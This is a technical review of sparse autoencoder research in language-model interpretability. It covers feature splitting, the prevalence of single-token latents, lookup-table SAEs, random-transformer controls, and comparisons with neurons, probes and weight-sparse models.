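*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons. The neurons were hard to interpret. One, for example, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

They had first tried to train models without superposition, including models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still responded to unrelated things. A simple example has four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to just one context, the model predicts that one perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it responds to two, the model always guesses between two tokens,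 for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with mixed responses, although nothing is in superposition.

"Towards Monosemanticity" trained SAEs on 8 billion of a model's MLP activations without changing the model, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. Most of its analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096. During training, the researchers periodically reset latents that had stopped responding, so that these would respond to activations the SAE was reconstructing badly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 were never active on 100 million examples, and 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers left out both groups.

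One of the remaining latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. It does not respond to some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different latent. No single neuron is equivalent to this latent. The neuron whose activity is most similar responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and the latent's direction draws on at least 27 neurons. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, the model predicted Arabic text less well.

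The researchers chose the Arabic latent because it is easy to check. To assess typical latents, one of them rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He scored each one out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text that activated the latent or neuron and the tokens that the latent or neuron made more likely. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form any hypothesis for a typical neuron. He rated examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The strongest examples alone can mislead, as with the "prime factors" neuron in Pythia-70M. The sample was small, with 162 latents and neurons in total.

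In a larger test, Bricken and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it. Claude then used only the explanation to predict how strongly the latent would respond to each of 540 tokens in new excerpts. Latents scored clearly higher than neurons on the rank correlation between predicted and true activations. In a further test, Claude judged from the explanation whether a latent would make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

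A dictionary of clear latents can still leave out much of what a layer does. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the improvement in loss that the MLP provides, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. These figures may overstate how much the dictionaries capture, because the remaining loss could involve a very large number of rare features.

### Feature splitting

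Larger dictionaries contain more specific latents, an effect Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. With 512 latents, only one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did. One responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, though the researchers saw no rule in its responses at first.

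The tokenizer caused the distinction between letters and digits. It usually merges two digits in a row into one token, so after a token with a single digit, the next token is unlikely to begin with another digit. The latent for digits raised the scores of other digits much less than the latent for letters did.

The small dictionaries also contained many latents that responded to every occurrence of one token and to nothing else, such as " P" at the start of a word. This puzzled Bricken and colleagues because the direct path from embedding to unembedding can already predict what follows a token, so using the MLP for this seemed wasteful. In larger dictionaries, the latent for " P" split into many, each responding to " P" in a different context and affecting the prediction of the next token differently. They concluded that the model had many such features, which the small dictionary had merged.

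Later work suggests an additional explanation. Chang and Bergen found that the weights needed for bigram predictions were concentrated in the first MLP of Pythia-1B. The MLP in the one-layer model may well contribute to bigram predictions too, because the direct path passes through only 128 dimensions and so cannot store a full bigram table.

Splitting raises the question of how many latents a dictionary should have. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suspect that an ideal set of features exists and that smaller dictionaries give a coarse summary of it. They also say that some features may form continuous families, in which case there would be no correct number.

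### How a model computes a latent

Researchers have traced the computation of a few latents in GELU-1L and GELU-2L, which have one and two layers and were trained on web text and Python code. A latent in the MLP depends on many neurons at once, which makes its inputs hard to follow, so the researchers approximated the MLP by its gradient at one example. This gives a direction in the residual stream, and its dot product with each row of the embedding matrix shows which tokens raise the latent. Passing the direction backwards through a head's $W_{OV}$ shows which tokens raise it when that head attends to them.

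One latent in GELU-1L responded to "is" in texts about religion and politics. The current token's embedding contributed most when the token was a form of "to be". One attention head contributed when it attended to words like "soul", "mythology" and "divine". The latent therefore combines the token, from the embedding, with its context, from attention. Another latent, for "it is", similarly took "is" from the embedding and "it" from an attention head.

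The method also uncovered an error in a label. A latent that seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark had an unexpected Hindi character among its highest-scoring tokens. When the researchers gave the model that character, the latent responded, though less strongly. The examples with the strongest activations would not have shown this.

The gradient can also mislead. For a latent that responds to the "'t" in words like "don't", attention's estimated contribution to the activation was only 0.34 in one example. But when the researchers swapped in the attention output from a text where the latent was inactive, the activation changed by 1.12.

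The researchers compared a second-layer latent in GELU-2L with all 16,384 first-layer latents, hoping that a handful would account for it. They found 512 with connection scores more than two standard deviations from the mean. A bell curve would put about 370 scores that far above the mean and about 750 that far away in either direction, so the result looks like a broad spread of weak connections. The model's connections may really be this dense, or the two SAEs may have divided the activations in ways that don't match.

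### Token latents in GPT-2 small

Most SAE work on larger models uses the residual stream, where single tokens dominate even more. Bricken and colleagues cite a report by Smith, who found mostly single-token latents in the residual stream of a six-layer model. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) has the most detailed measurements. Dooms and Wilhelm examined a widely used public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and estimated that 35 to 45% of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

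To get such figures, they gave GPT-2 every token in its vocabulary, each preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and recorded which latents responded. At layer 8, 76% of the latents responded to at least one token in isolation. For 39% of these, the token that activated the latent most strongly also predicted what it responded to in longer texts, and for 66% at least one of the activating tokens did. The minority of latents that responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens had more interesting meanings.

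The detailed measurements cover layers 5 to 11, just above the base level. The share of token latents is probably higher in lower layers, because before the first layer a latent in GPT-2 could respond only to a token and its position. Dooms and Wilhelm also observed that single tokens most often activate latents in early layers, and pairs do so in later ones. This fits the evidence that GPT-2 takes several layers to assemble split words. But the higher share is an extrapolation, and a count of token latents in the first four layers would be more convincing.

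Dictionary size also affects the result here, but not quite as it did in the one-layer model, where single-token latents appeared in small dictionaries and split by context in larger ones. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the smallest dictionaries had too few latents to represent tokens individually, medium ones had latents for groups of tokens, and the largest had latents for specific tokens. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies used different models, layers and kinds of activation. As dictionaries grow, they may first develop single-token latents and then split them by context.

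### Why common tokens take up the dictionary

Dooms and Wilhelm attribute the token latents to the SAE's training data and the geometry of the activations. The activation at a position is usually similar to the one the same token produces on its own. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens are generally enough to approximate the activation in any layer. This similarity concerns only direction. *Tokenized SAEs*, a longer post with the same main title, points out that the approximation would predict the next token much less well than the real activation.

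Common tokens are also far more frequent than any particular longer context. In OpenWebText, about 2,000 short sequences occur more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one. An SAE's training loss is an average over activations, so frequent ones count for more. Suppose a token makes up 4% of the text, a subtle pattern occurs at one position in 100,000, and the SAE has one latent to spare. If that latent removes the same amount of error per occurrence either way, using it for the token lowers the average loss 4,000 times as much as using it for the pattern.

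Dooms and Wilhelm call this class imbalance, a term for training data in which some categories vastly outnumber others. If their account is right, SAEs should reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and they found this in layers 5, 8 and 11. Common tokens also activated fewer latents, which is expected if the dictionary has entries specifically for them. The evidence is correlational, since common tokens differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, GPT-2 itself was trained on far more examples of common tokens. A direct test would be to train an SAE on data in which every token is equally frequent.

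### A lookup table for tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to store one vector $W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary and add it to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

The encoder stays the same. Each entry in the table starts as the activation that its token produces on its own, and training adjusts it. The latents no longer have to reconstruct the token and can represent what the context adds. For GPT-2 small with 12,288 latents, the table triples the total size by adding about 39 million parameters to the SAE's 19 million.

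With the table, SAEs on layer 8 needed about 25% fewer active latents to reconstruct activations equally well. Top-k SAEs reached the accuracy of ordinary ones 6 to 10 times faster across layers 5 to 11. The table also helped in a larger model, Pythia-1.4B. Replacing the activations at layer 12 with SAE reconstructions raised the model's loss by 7.6% without the table and 4.5% with it, though both SAEs had received little training.

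The share of latents that respond to a single token fell below 5%, which was partly guaranteed because the table now encodes individual tokens in their place. The more important question is whether the freed latents represent something worth knowing. Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 latents from each of five SAEs, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. They used scales from 1 to 5 for complexity, from single tokens to deep meaning, and for consistency, from no discernible pattern to no exceptions.

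| SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Public SAE | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard with lookup table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Top-k | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Top-k with lookup table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Complexity rose in both comparisons, but with 20 latents per SAE the differences are only suggestive, as Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge. A mistake in the experiments on this layer also left the table in the standard SAE untrained.

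The longer post lists the first 25 latents of a top-k SAE with the table. Many are still quite local, such as those for "shown that" and "found that", a number followed by "feet" or "metres", and "to" and "and" with any one token between them. Two are labelled as the "second token" of a word. One responds to movie storylines. Another is labelled as activating only when the current token has occurred earlier in the text, which resembles what induction heads detect. Four of the 25 responded too weakly to label, and two remained unexplained.

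*Tokenized SAEs* reports that 10 to 50% of the latents in layers 5 to 10 were dead with the table, in some cases twice as many as without it. The post also addresses the objection that the table builds an assumption about the model into the tool for studying it, responding that constraints are often useful in interpretability and that token information remains prominent even in the later layers of Gemma 2B. The assumption is reasonable near the input, where the vector undoubtedly contains the token, but it is less obviously right in later layers, where the table could absorb something that the model computes and that merely correlates with the token. Temporal SAEs, a variant from ICLR 2026, address the same bias towards local, token-specific concepts.

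### The same latent at different depths

An SAE trained on one layer cannot show what happens to a latent in the next layer. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on the residual stream vectors from every layer of a model, mainly using Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The SAE treats vectors from different layers as separate examples and represents each with at most 32 latents.

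For an individual token, most latents were active at only one layer. Across many tokens, the same latent could be active at several layers. Researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues treated the layer at which a latent is active as a random variable, weighting each layer by the latent's strength there, and calculated the variance. Suppose a latent is active only at layer 1 for half of its tokens and only at layer 5 for the other half. The variance is 0 for each token but 4 over all its tokens. In the Pythia models, the average variance for a single token was between 1% and 10% of the variance for the latent over all its tokens.

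In base-level research, a latent from one layer may therefore not describe the next, even at the same position. Lawson and colleagues speculate that early layers mainly encode the token and its position, but they did not label the latents to check. If a latent did represent only the token, one might expect it to stay active through several layers, because the embedding remains in the sum. If it were inactive at the next layer, the information might still be present, since only 32 latents can be active at once and others may have become stronger.

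In larger models, activations at adjacent layers were more similar, and latents were active across a wider range of layers. Before training the SAE, Lawson and colleagues also translated each layer's activations into a format closer to the last layer's. They expected this to spread latents over more layers. It did for single tokens, but over many tokens the spread decreased.

These SAEs' reconstructions miss about 10% of the variance in Pythia-70M and 9% in GPT-2 small. Replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.57 and 0.76, respectively. An increase of 0.76 means that the probability of the correct next token roughly halves on average, so the missing variance contains information that the models use to predict tokens.

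### Do token latents describe the model or the text?

If a latent responds to every " P" and to nothing else, knowing when it is active adds little to what one could learn from the tokenizer. A lookup table with one vector per token can replace such latents and improve the reconstruction. A count of interpretable latents, used to measure how well people understand GPT-2's early layers, will include many of them. They are easy to label and score well on automated tests because a language model can predict perfectly when they are active.

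The direction of a token latent is more informative than its label. In the SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm studied, the most common tokens had their own latents, while rarer ones shared a latent with tokens of similar meaning. According to the longer post, related tokens such as "cat" and "Cat" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.8 in GPT-2. The tokenizer assigns these tokens unrelated numbers, so the model must have learned the similarity.

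A latent's effects on later computation are also properties of the model. Bricken and colleagues stress that they gave their SAEs no information about how the model uses its activations. If removing a latent changes the predictions in a way that fits its label, the training text alone cannot explain the match. They showed such changes for latents such as the Arabic one. Dooms and Wilhelm measured how well whole SAEs preserve GPT-2's predictions, but not how removing a single token latent affects them.

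Latents for a token in a particular context, such as "the" in physics texts, are harder to judge. The model may have a feature for the combination, or it may represent "the" and physics separately. Even if the features are separate, an SAE can learn a combined latent because this reduces the sparsity penalty. If the two features are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, using two latents gives a penalty of $2\lambda$, compared with $1.41\lambda$ for one latent along their sum. In a top-k SAE, the combined latent uses one of the $k$ places instead of two.

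Bricken and colleagues think that combined features, such as one for "the" in physics text, are at least partly real. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, its next-token scores would be the sum of one set favoring words that follow "the" and another favoring words common in physics. A combined feature allows sharper predictions. This argument applies best to their one-layer model, where the MLP's output goes straight to the unembedding. In GPT-2, later layers can combine the two, so the model has less need for a combined feature in its early layers.

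A token latent's label and activating examples alone are not enough to show whether it reflects anything the model learned. An SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained on a copy of their model with shuffled weights also had many single-token latents.

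## Whether the features belong to the model: random and purpose-built models as controls

A researcher can train an SAE on any set of vectors, including vectors from a network that has learned nothing. A latent that responds only to the word "papers" could therefore come from the text and the SAE, with no contribution from the model's training.

The most direct test is to keep the text and the SAE procedure the same and give the model random weights.

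### Random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
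| Re-randomized | Random | Random |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

In the re-randomized versions, each weight comes from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the corresponding trained matrix. In the noise control, a word such as "papers" gets a different vector each time it appears, so no layer can detect it.

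The SAEs kept 32 latents active per token and had 64 times as many latents as the model has dimensions (32,768 for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B). Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each one. They then tested the explanations with a method called fuzzing, in which Llama was given excerpts with some tokens marked and had to judge from the explanation whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 on this test.

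In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The scores did not separate the trained and randomized versions of Pythia-410M either. In the 70M, 160M and 410M models, scores fell with depth in both versions, so the labels worked best near the input. Scores in Pythia-1B did not decline overall.

The randomized models were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on two measures of reconstruction, explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The step-0 models differed more from the trained ones than the re-randomized models did, especially in the total strength of their latents. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because training changes the size of the weights, and their re-randomization keeps the trained size. Another common measure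 is how much an SAE's reconstruction raises the model's loss, but it is useless here because a random model predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

They also trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with one million tokens instead of a billion. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much worse, and their label scores were much lower in later layers but only slightly lower in the earliest ones. An SAE near the input can therefore get good label scores even when neither the model nor the SAE has learned much.

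### Random weights preserve token identity

A random embedding matrix still gives every token its own fixed vector. In Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of only about ±0.04, so an SAE can easily tell tokens apart. The embedding remains in the residual stream as one term of the sum. The noise control is the only version that removes this token information and the only one whose labels scored near chance, even though all its later weights are trained.

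Heap and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. If an activation is a sparse combination of features, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise},$$

which is a combination of the same sparse $z$ with different directions. A random layer can thus pass on sparse structure that was already in the text. In toy experiments, random MLPs also seemed to create some, since SAEs could describe their outputs with fewer latents even when the inputs were plain noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

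The explanations can make such latents look more impressive than they are. In layer 20 of the fully re-randomized Pythia-6.9B, one latent's strongest examples were all on the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama's explanation was nouns for individuals or entities that possess something or have authority over it. Another latent, in layer 4, responded to "Christian" in "Hans Christian Andersen" and "Christian leaders", and its explanation mentioned religion and technology.

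To measure how tied a latent is to particular tokens, Heap and colleagues added up its activation on each token in its strongest examples, converted the totals to proportions $p_t$, and computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds only to the token "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Entropy rose with depth in trained models. It tended to be lower in randomized models, whose latents did not become more complex in later layers. By this measure, trained and randomized models should be hardest to tell apart near the input.

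Entropy is a rough measure of abstractness, as they acknowledge. A latent that responds to "the" only in physics texts would have an entropy of 0 even though it depends on context, and so would a latent that responds to "or" only when it completes "poor". Entropy would therefore miss much of what early layers are thought to do.

The results are less damaging for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues report that randomized versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and that the gap between trained and randomized models narrowed as models grew. Bricken and colleagues also found that label scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues used larger dictionaries for larger models, with about five latents per vocabulary token in Pythia-6.9B and fewer than one in Pythia-70M, which could make single-token latents more common. But SAEs with only 4,096 latents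 got similar label scores on Pythia-1B, so dictionary size probably doesn't fully explain the narrowing gap.

Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. They tested one family of models and one text corpus, with one language model writing the explanations. They also found a difference that the average scores do not reflect. Some latents in trained Pythia-6.9B responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations, while latents in the random versions were generally harder to explain if they responded to more tokens.

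Part of the problem may be the written explanations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people four excerpts that activated a latent and one that didn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. For 56 latents from SmolLM2 135M, people were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the latents were very clear, with over 80% correct, and one in seven were nearly meaningless, with under 30%. The lowest layer studied, layer 9 of 30, is at about the edge of the base level. This test avoids vague labels, but people would also easily find the odd one out for a "Stark" latent in a random network, so the test still needs a random control.

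### Random parts in the SAE

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. They worked mainly on layer 12 of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a model at about the upper limit of "small". In one baseline they froze the decoder at random values, so the latents' directions could not adapt to the model. In another they froze the encoder at random values, so what each latent responded to was random and training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random start.

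These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on every measure:

| Measure | With random parts | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts through latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that SAEs may reduce most of their error through small adjustments to their starting directions. The label scores may also be good because activations for the same token lie close together, so even a random direction will respond most strongly to a few tokens. That effect should be greatest in early layers, but these experiments covered only middle and later ones.

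They also made artificial activations by combining 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, the top-k SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most common ones. In a language model's first layers, the most common features would include frequent tokens, which fits Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation of why token latents fill the dictionary.

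### When SAEs disagree

If an SAE recovered the model's own features, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find the same ones. But Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. The features also depend on dictionary size, because larger dictionaries split latents into narrower ones. Even if SAEs did agree, that would not show that the features belong to the model, since a latent for " the" would probably recur in SAEs trained on random transformers too. Recurrence across dictionaries also does not show that a latent's label is correct, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies.

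The units used to record activations can also change the result. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied vectors near a network's output, where the final matrix can stretch some directions much more than others. If it stretches one direction by 100 and another by 1, errors that were equal along the two directions before stretching count 10,000 to 1 in the SAE's squared error. In synthetic data with this much distortion, the average similarity between learned and true directions was 0.506. Undoing the stretching raised it to 0.913, although both versions contained the same information. But when Xiao and Wilson generated the features in the stretched space, SAEs recovered them better there. Nobody knows in which coordinates, if any, a language model's features are sparse.

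An SAE's description can also be unstable when the input changes slightly. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied the set of latents active on a noun, mainly in Gemma 3 270M. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add latents to the set without removing any. They built 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives and measured the share of the noun's original latents that disappeared:

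$$R = \frac{\lvert F(\text{shovel}) \setminus F(\text{yellow shovel}) \rvert}{\lvert F(\text{shovel}) \rvert}$$

If 40 latents are active on "shovel" and only 25 of them stay active when "yellow" is added, then $R = 15/40$, or 37.5%. Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much people thought the concept had changed and how much the set of latents had changed. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs had behaved as expected, keeping the old latents and adding new ones.

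Top-k SAEs can never fully pass this test, because every latent that switches on forces another off. In other SAEs, losing a latent is not necessarily a defect, because the model itself may replace its feature for a shovel with one for a yellow shovel. In a model with rotary positions, the embedding of "shovel" is the same after any adjective, so any change in the set of active latents must involve attention and cannot appear before the first attention block.

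Bolik and colleagues also grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by their shared latents. The best such grouping matched human categories less well than the best grouping from the model's plain embeddings. Within a category, overlap in latents had almost no correlation with people's judgments of how typical each member was.

### Neurons and linear probes as alternatives

An MLP already does roughly what an SAE does. Its output is the sum of its neurons' output directions, each weighted by that neuron's activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) therefore scored neurons on a benchmark designed for SAEs. It also included transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. The paper tested five models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-70M.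 The scores below are for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Method | Accuracy of labels | Probing with a few units | Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Neurons, ten strongest only | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 |

The SAE's labels were more accurate than the neurons' labels, but keeping only the ten strongest neurons for each token made the neurons' labels nearly as accurate. Random neurons did better in the probing test than the ten strongest trained neurons. SAEs had a larger advantage in separating correlated properties such as gender and profession (0.170 against 0.041 for neurons), though Ye and colleagues found that measure very unstable.

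One author also rated 50 latents or neurons from each method without knowing their source, and could interpret 15 of the SAE's latents, 14 of the neurons and 27 of the transcoder's latents. In contrast, the blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues strongly favoured latents over neurons. The models, layers and rating scales all differ, and each result relies on a single rater who helped write the paper.

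Although the transcoder's latents and the MLP's neurons had similar scores, most latents pointed in a different direction from every neuron. Of the transcoder's 16,384 latents, 66% had no neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.3, and only 3.2% had one above 0.9. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated features that the neurons mix together or introduced features that the MLP doesn't have. Neurons may compare less well in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found compound words spread over several neurons that also respond to unrelated phrases.

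Linear probes are a better comparison when the researcher already knows what to look for. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents contain no information that the activations lack. They could still make that information easier to extract, since a ReLU can separate overlapping features that a linear probe cannot, but this advantage has been hard to demonstrate. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe classifiers for Gemma models that did better with SAE latents than with the activation at the last token. The apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE latents pooled over a whole text with a probe that could also draw on every token.

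The same survey reports a test of steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Shifting activations along the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts scored 84.5, while the same technique with SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may account for part of the gap.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Nobody knows what the right features are, which weakens all these comparisons. Some researchers have therefore trained models whose parts are easier to identify.

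In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code with most weights held at zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero, including in the embedding matrix. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries, until about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so the model has little room to spread a concept over many of them.

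Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. To find the circuit a model used for each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could solve it when every other part was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

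One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The embeddings distinguish the token for a bracket and a double quote from the token for a bracket and a single quote. One neuron in the first MLP responds positively to both tokens, so it detects an opening quote. A second neuron is positive for the double quote and negative for the single quote. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

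In another task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three coordinates, which an attention head combines into a bracket detector. The head averages this detector over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is above a threshold. If the detector gives 1 for each opening bracket and the threshold is 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2 and passes. If the same list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average drops to 0.05, so the model should close it with only one bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

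In these circuits, the base level turns tokens into a few simple categories that later attention heads need. This is direct evidence about early representations, because the circuits include every connection from the embedding to the answer. However, the researchers chose the tasks because they seemed simple, and some of the neurons also responded to other things in ordinary code.

At a fixed model size, sparser weights make circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model makes circuits smaller and predictions better, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also have to be trained from scratch and are very inefficient to run. In preliminary work, the team trained maps between the activations of a sparse model and an existing dense one, so that the sparse model could help explain the dense one.

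*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of dense models, including Pythia-70M.

### The Sparse Transformer and what SAEs recover from it

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the activations instead of the weights. Their model has five layers and a width of 256, and they trained it on TinyStories. Each MLP computes

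$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}x)\big)$$

with 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight strongest stay active at each token. The output is therefore a sum of at most eight known directions, which is exactly the structure that an SAE assumes.

A dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer reached the same loss, so in this case sparsity cost eight times as many neurons. Across 35 models, with $M$ the number of neurons divided by the model's width and $K$ the number allowed to be active, the loss roughly followed

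$$L = 1.696\, M^{-0.038} K^{-0.015}.$$

By this formula, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant.

The sparse model's neurons were much easier to label than those of dense models. GPT-4o mini was given a description of a neuron and judged whether that neuron would respond to new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for the dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. One first-layer neuron responded to verbs of planning, such as "plan", "brainstorm" and "discuss", so even the base level had categories broader than a single token. The comparison did not include an untrained sparse model, which matters most for first-layer neurons that respond to one word.

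The circuits are better evidence that the model uses its neurons. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all other neurons set to zero, eleven were enough to keep 95% of that probability. The first-layer neurons among them included detectors for "for", "something" and "to". Removing the eleven cut the probability to a fifth. Of 15 further prompts, 14 needed no more than 50 neurons to keep 95% of the original probability, and the median was 12.

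Because the true directions are known, Korznikov and colleagues could check whether an SAE finds them. They gave it ideal conditions, with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, and trained it on the output of the third layer's MLP. It reconstructed this output with an error of 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest latent was 0.465. The same number of random directions in 256 dimensions would give about 0.24. A transcoder reached an average similarity of 0.709, with an error of 1%.

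This is the clearest evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions. Several sets of directions can add up to nearly the same outputs, and the SAE's training objective doesn't favor the model's own. A transcoder has to produce the MLP's output from its input, which also constrains when each latent switches on. The ranking stayed the same with other types of SAE and other numbers of active latents.

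Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Features that had separate neurons in the sparse network shared neurons in the dense one, as the theory of superposition predicts.

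The recovery test uses the third layer because early layers were expected to reflect surface statistics, so it doesn't cover the base level. SAEs might do better in the first layer, where less information from other tokens has arrived to cause collisions, or they might find only the tokens.

### The case for SAEs

Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that much of the dispute comes from treating different claims about SAEs as one: that an SAE recovers the true features, that its latents have accurate descriptions, that it identifies what the model uses in its computation, or that it is useful for some task. Evidence for or against one claim does not settle the others. For example, an SAE that fails to recover features in synthetic data may still find a pattern that nobody had thought to look for, which a probe cannot do because it needs labels.

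Some failures may also come from poor settings. In one synthetic experiment, a top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents active, but 23.4% when it kept 50. In the artificial data of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, top-k SAEs recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. In a real model, however, nobody knows how many features are active or how common each one is.

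For claims about what a model uses, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend editing a latent without disturbing anything else. If $h$ is the activation, $D$ the decoder matrix, and $z$ and $z'$ the latents before and after the edit, the researcher should continue the run from

$$h' = h + D(z' - z).$$

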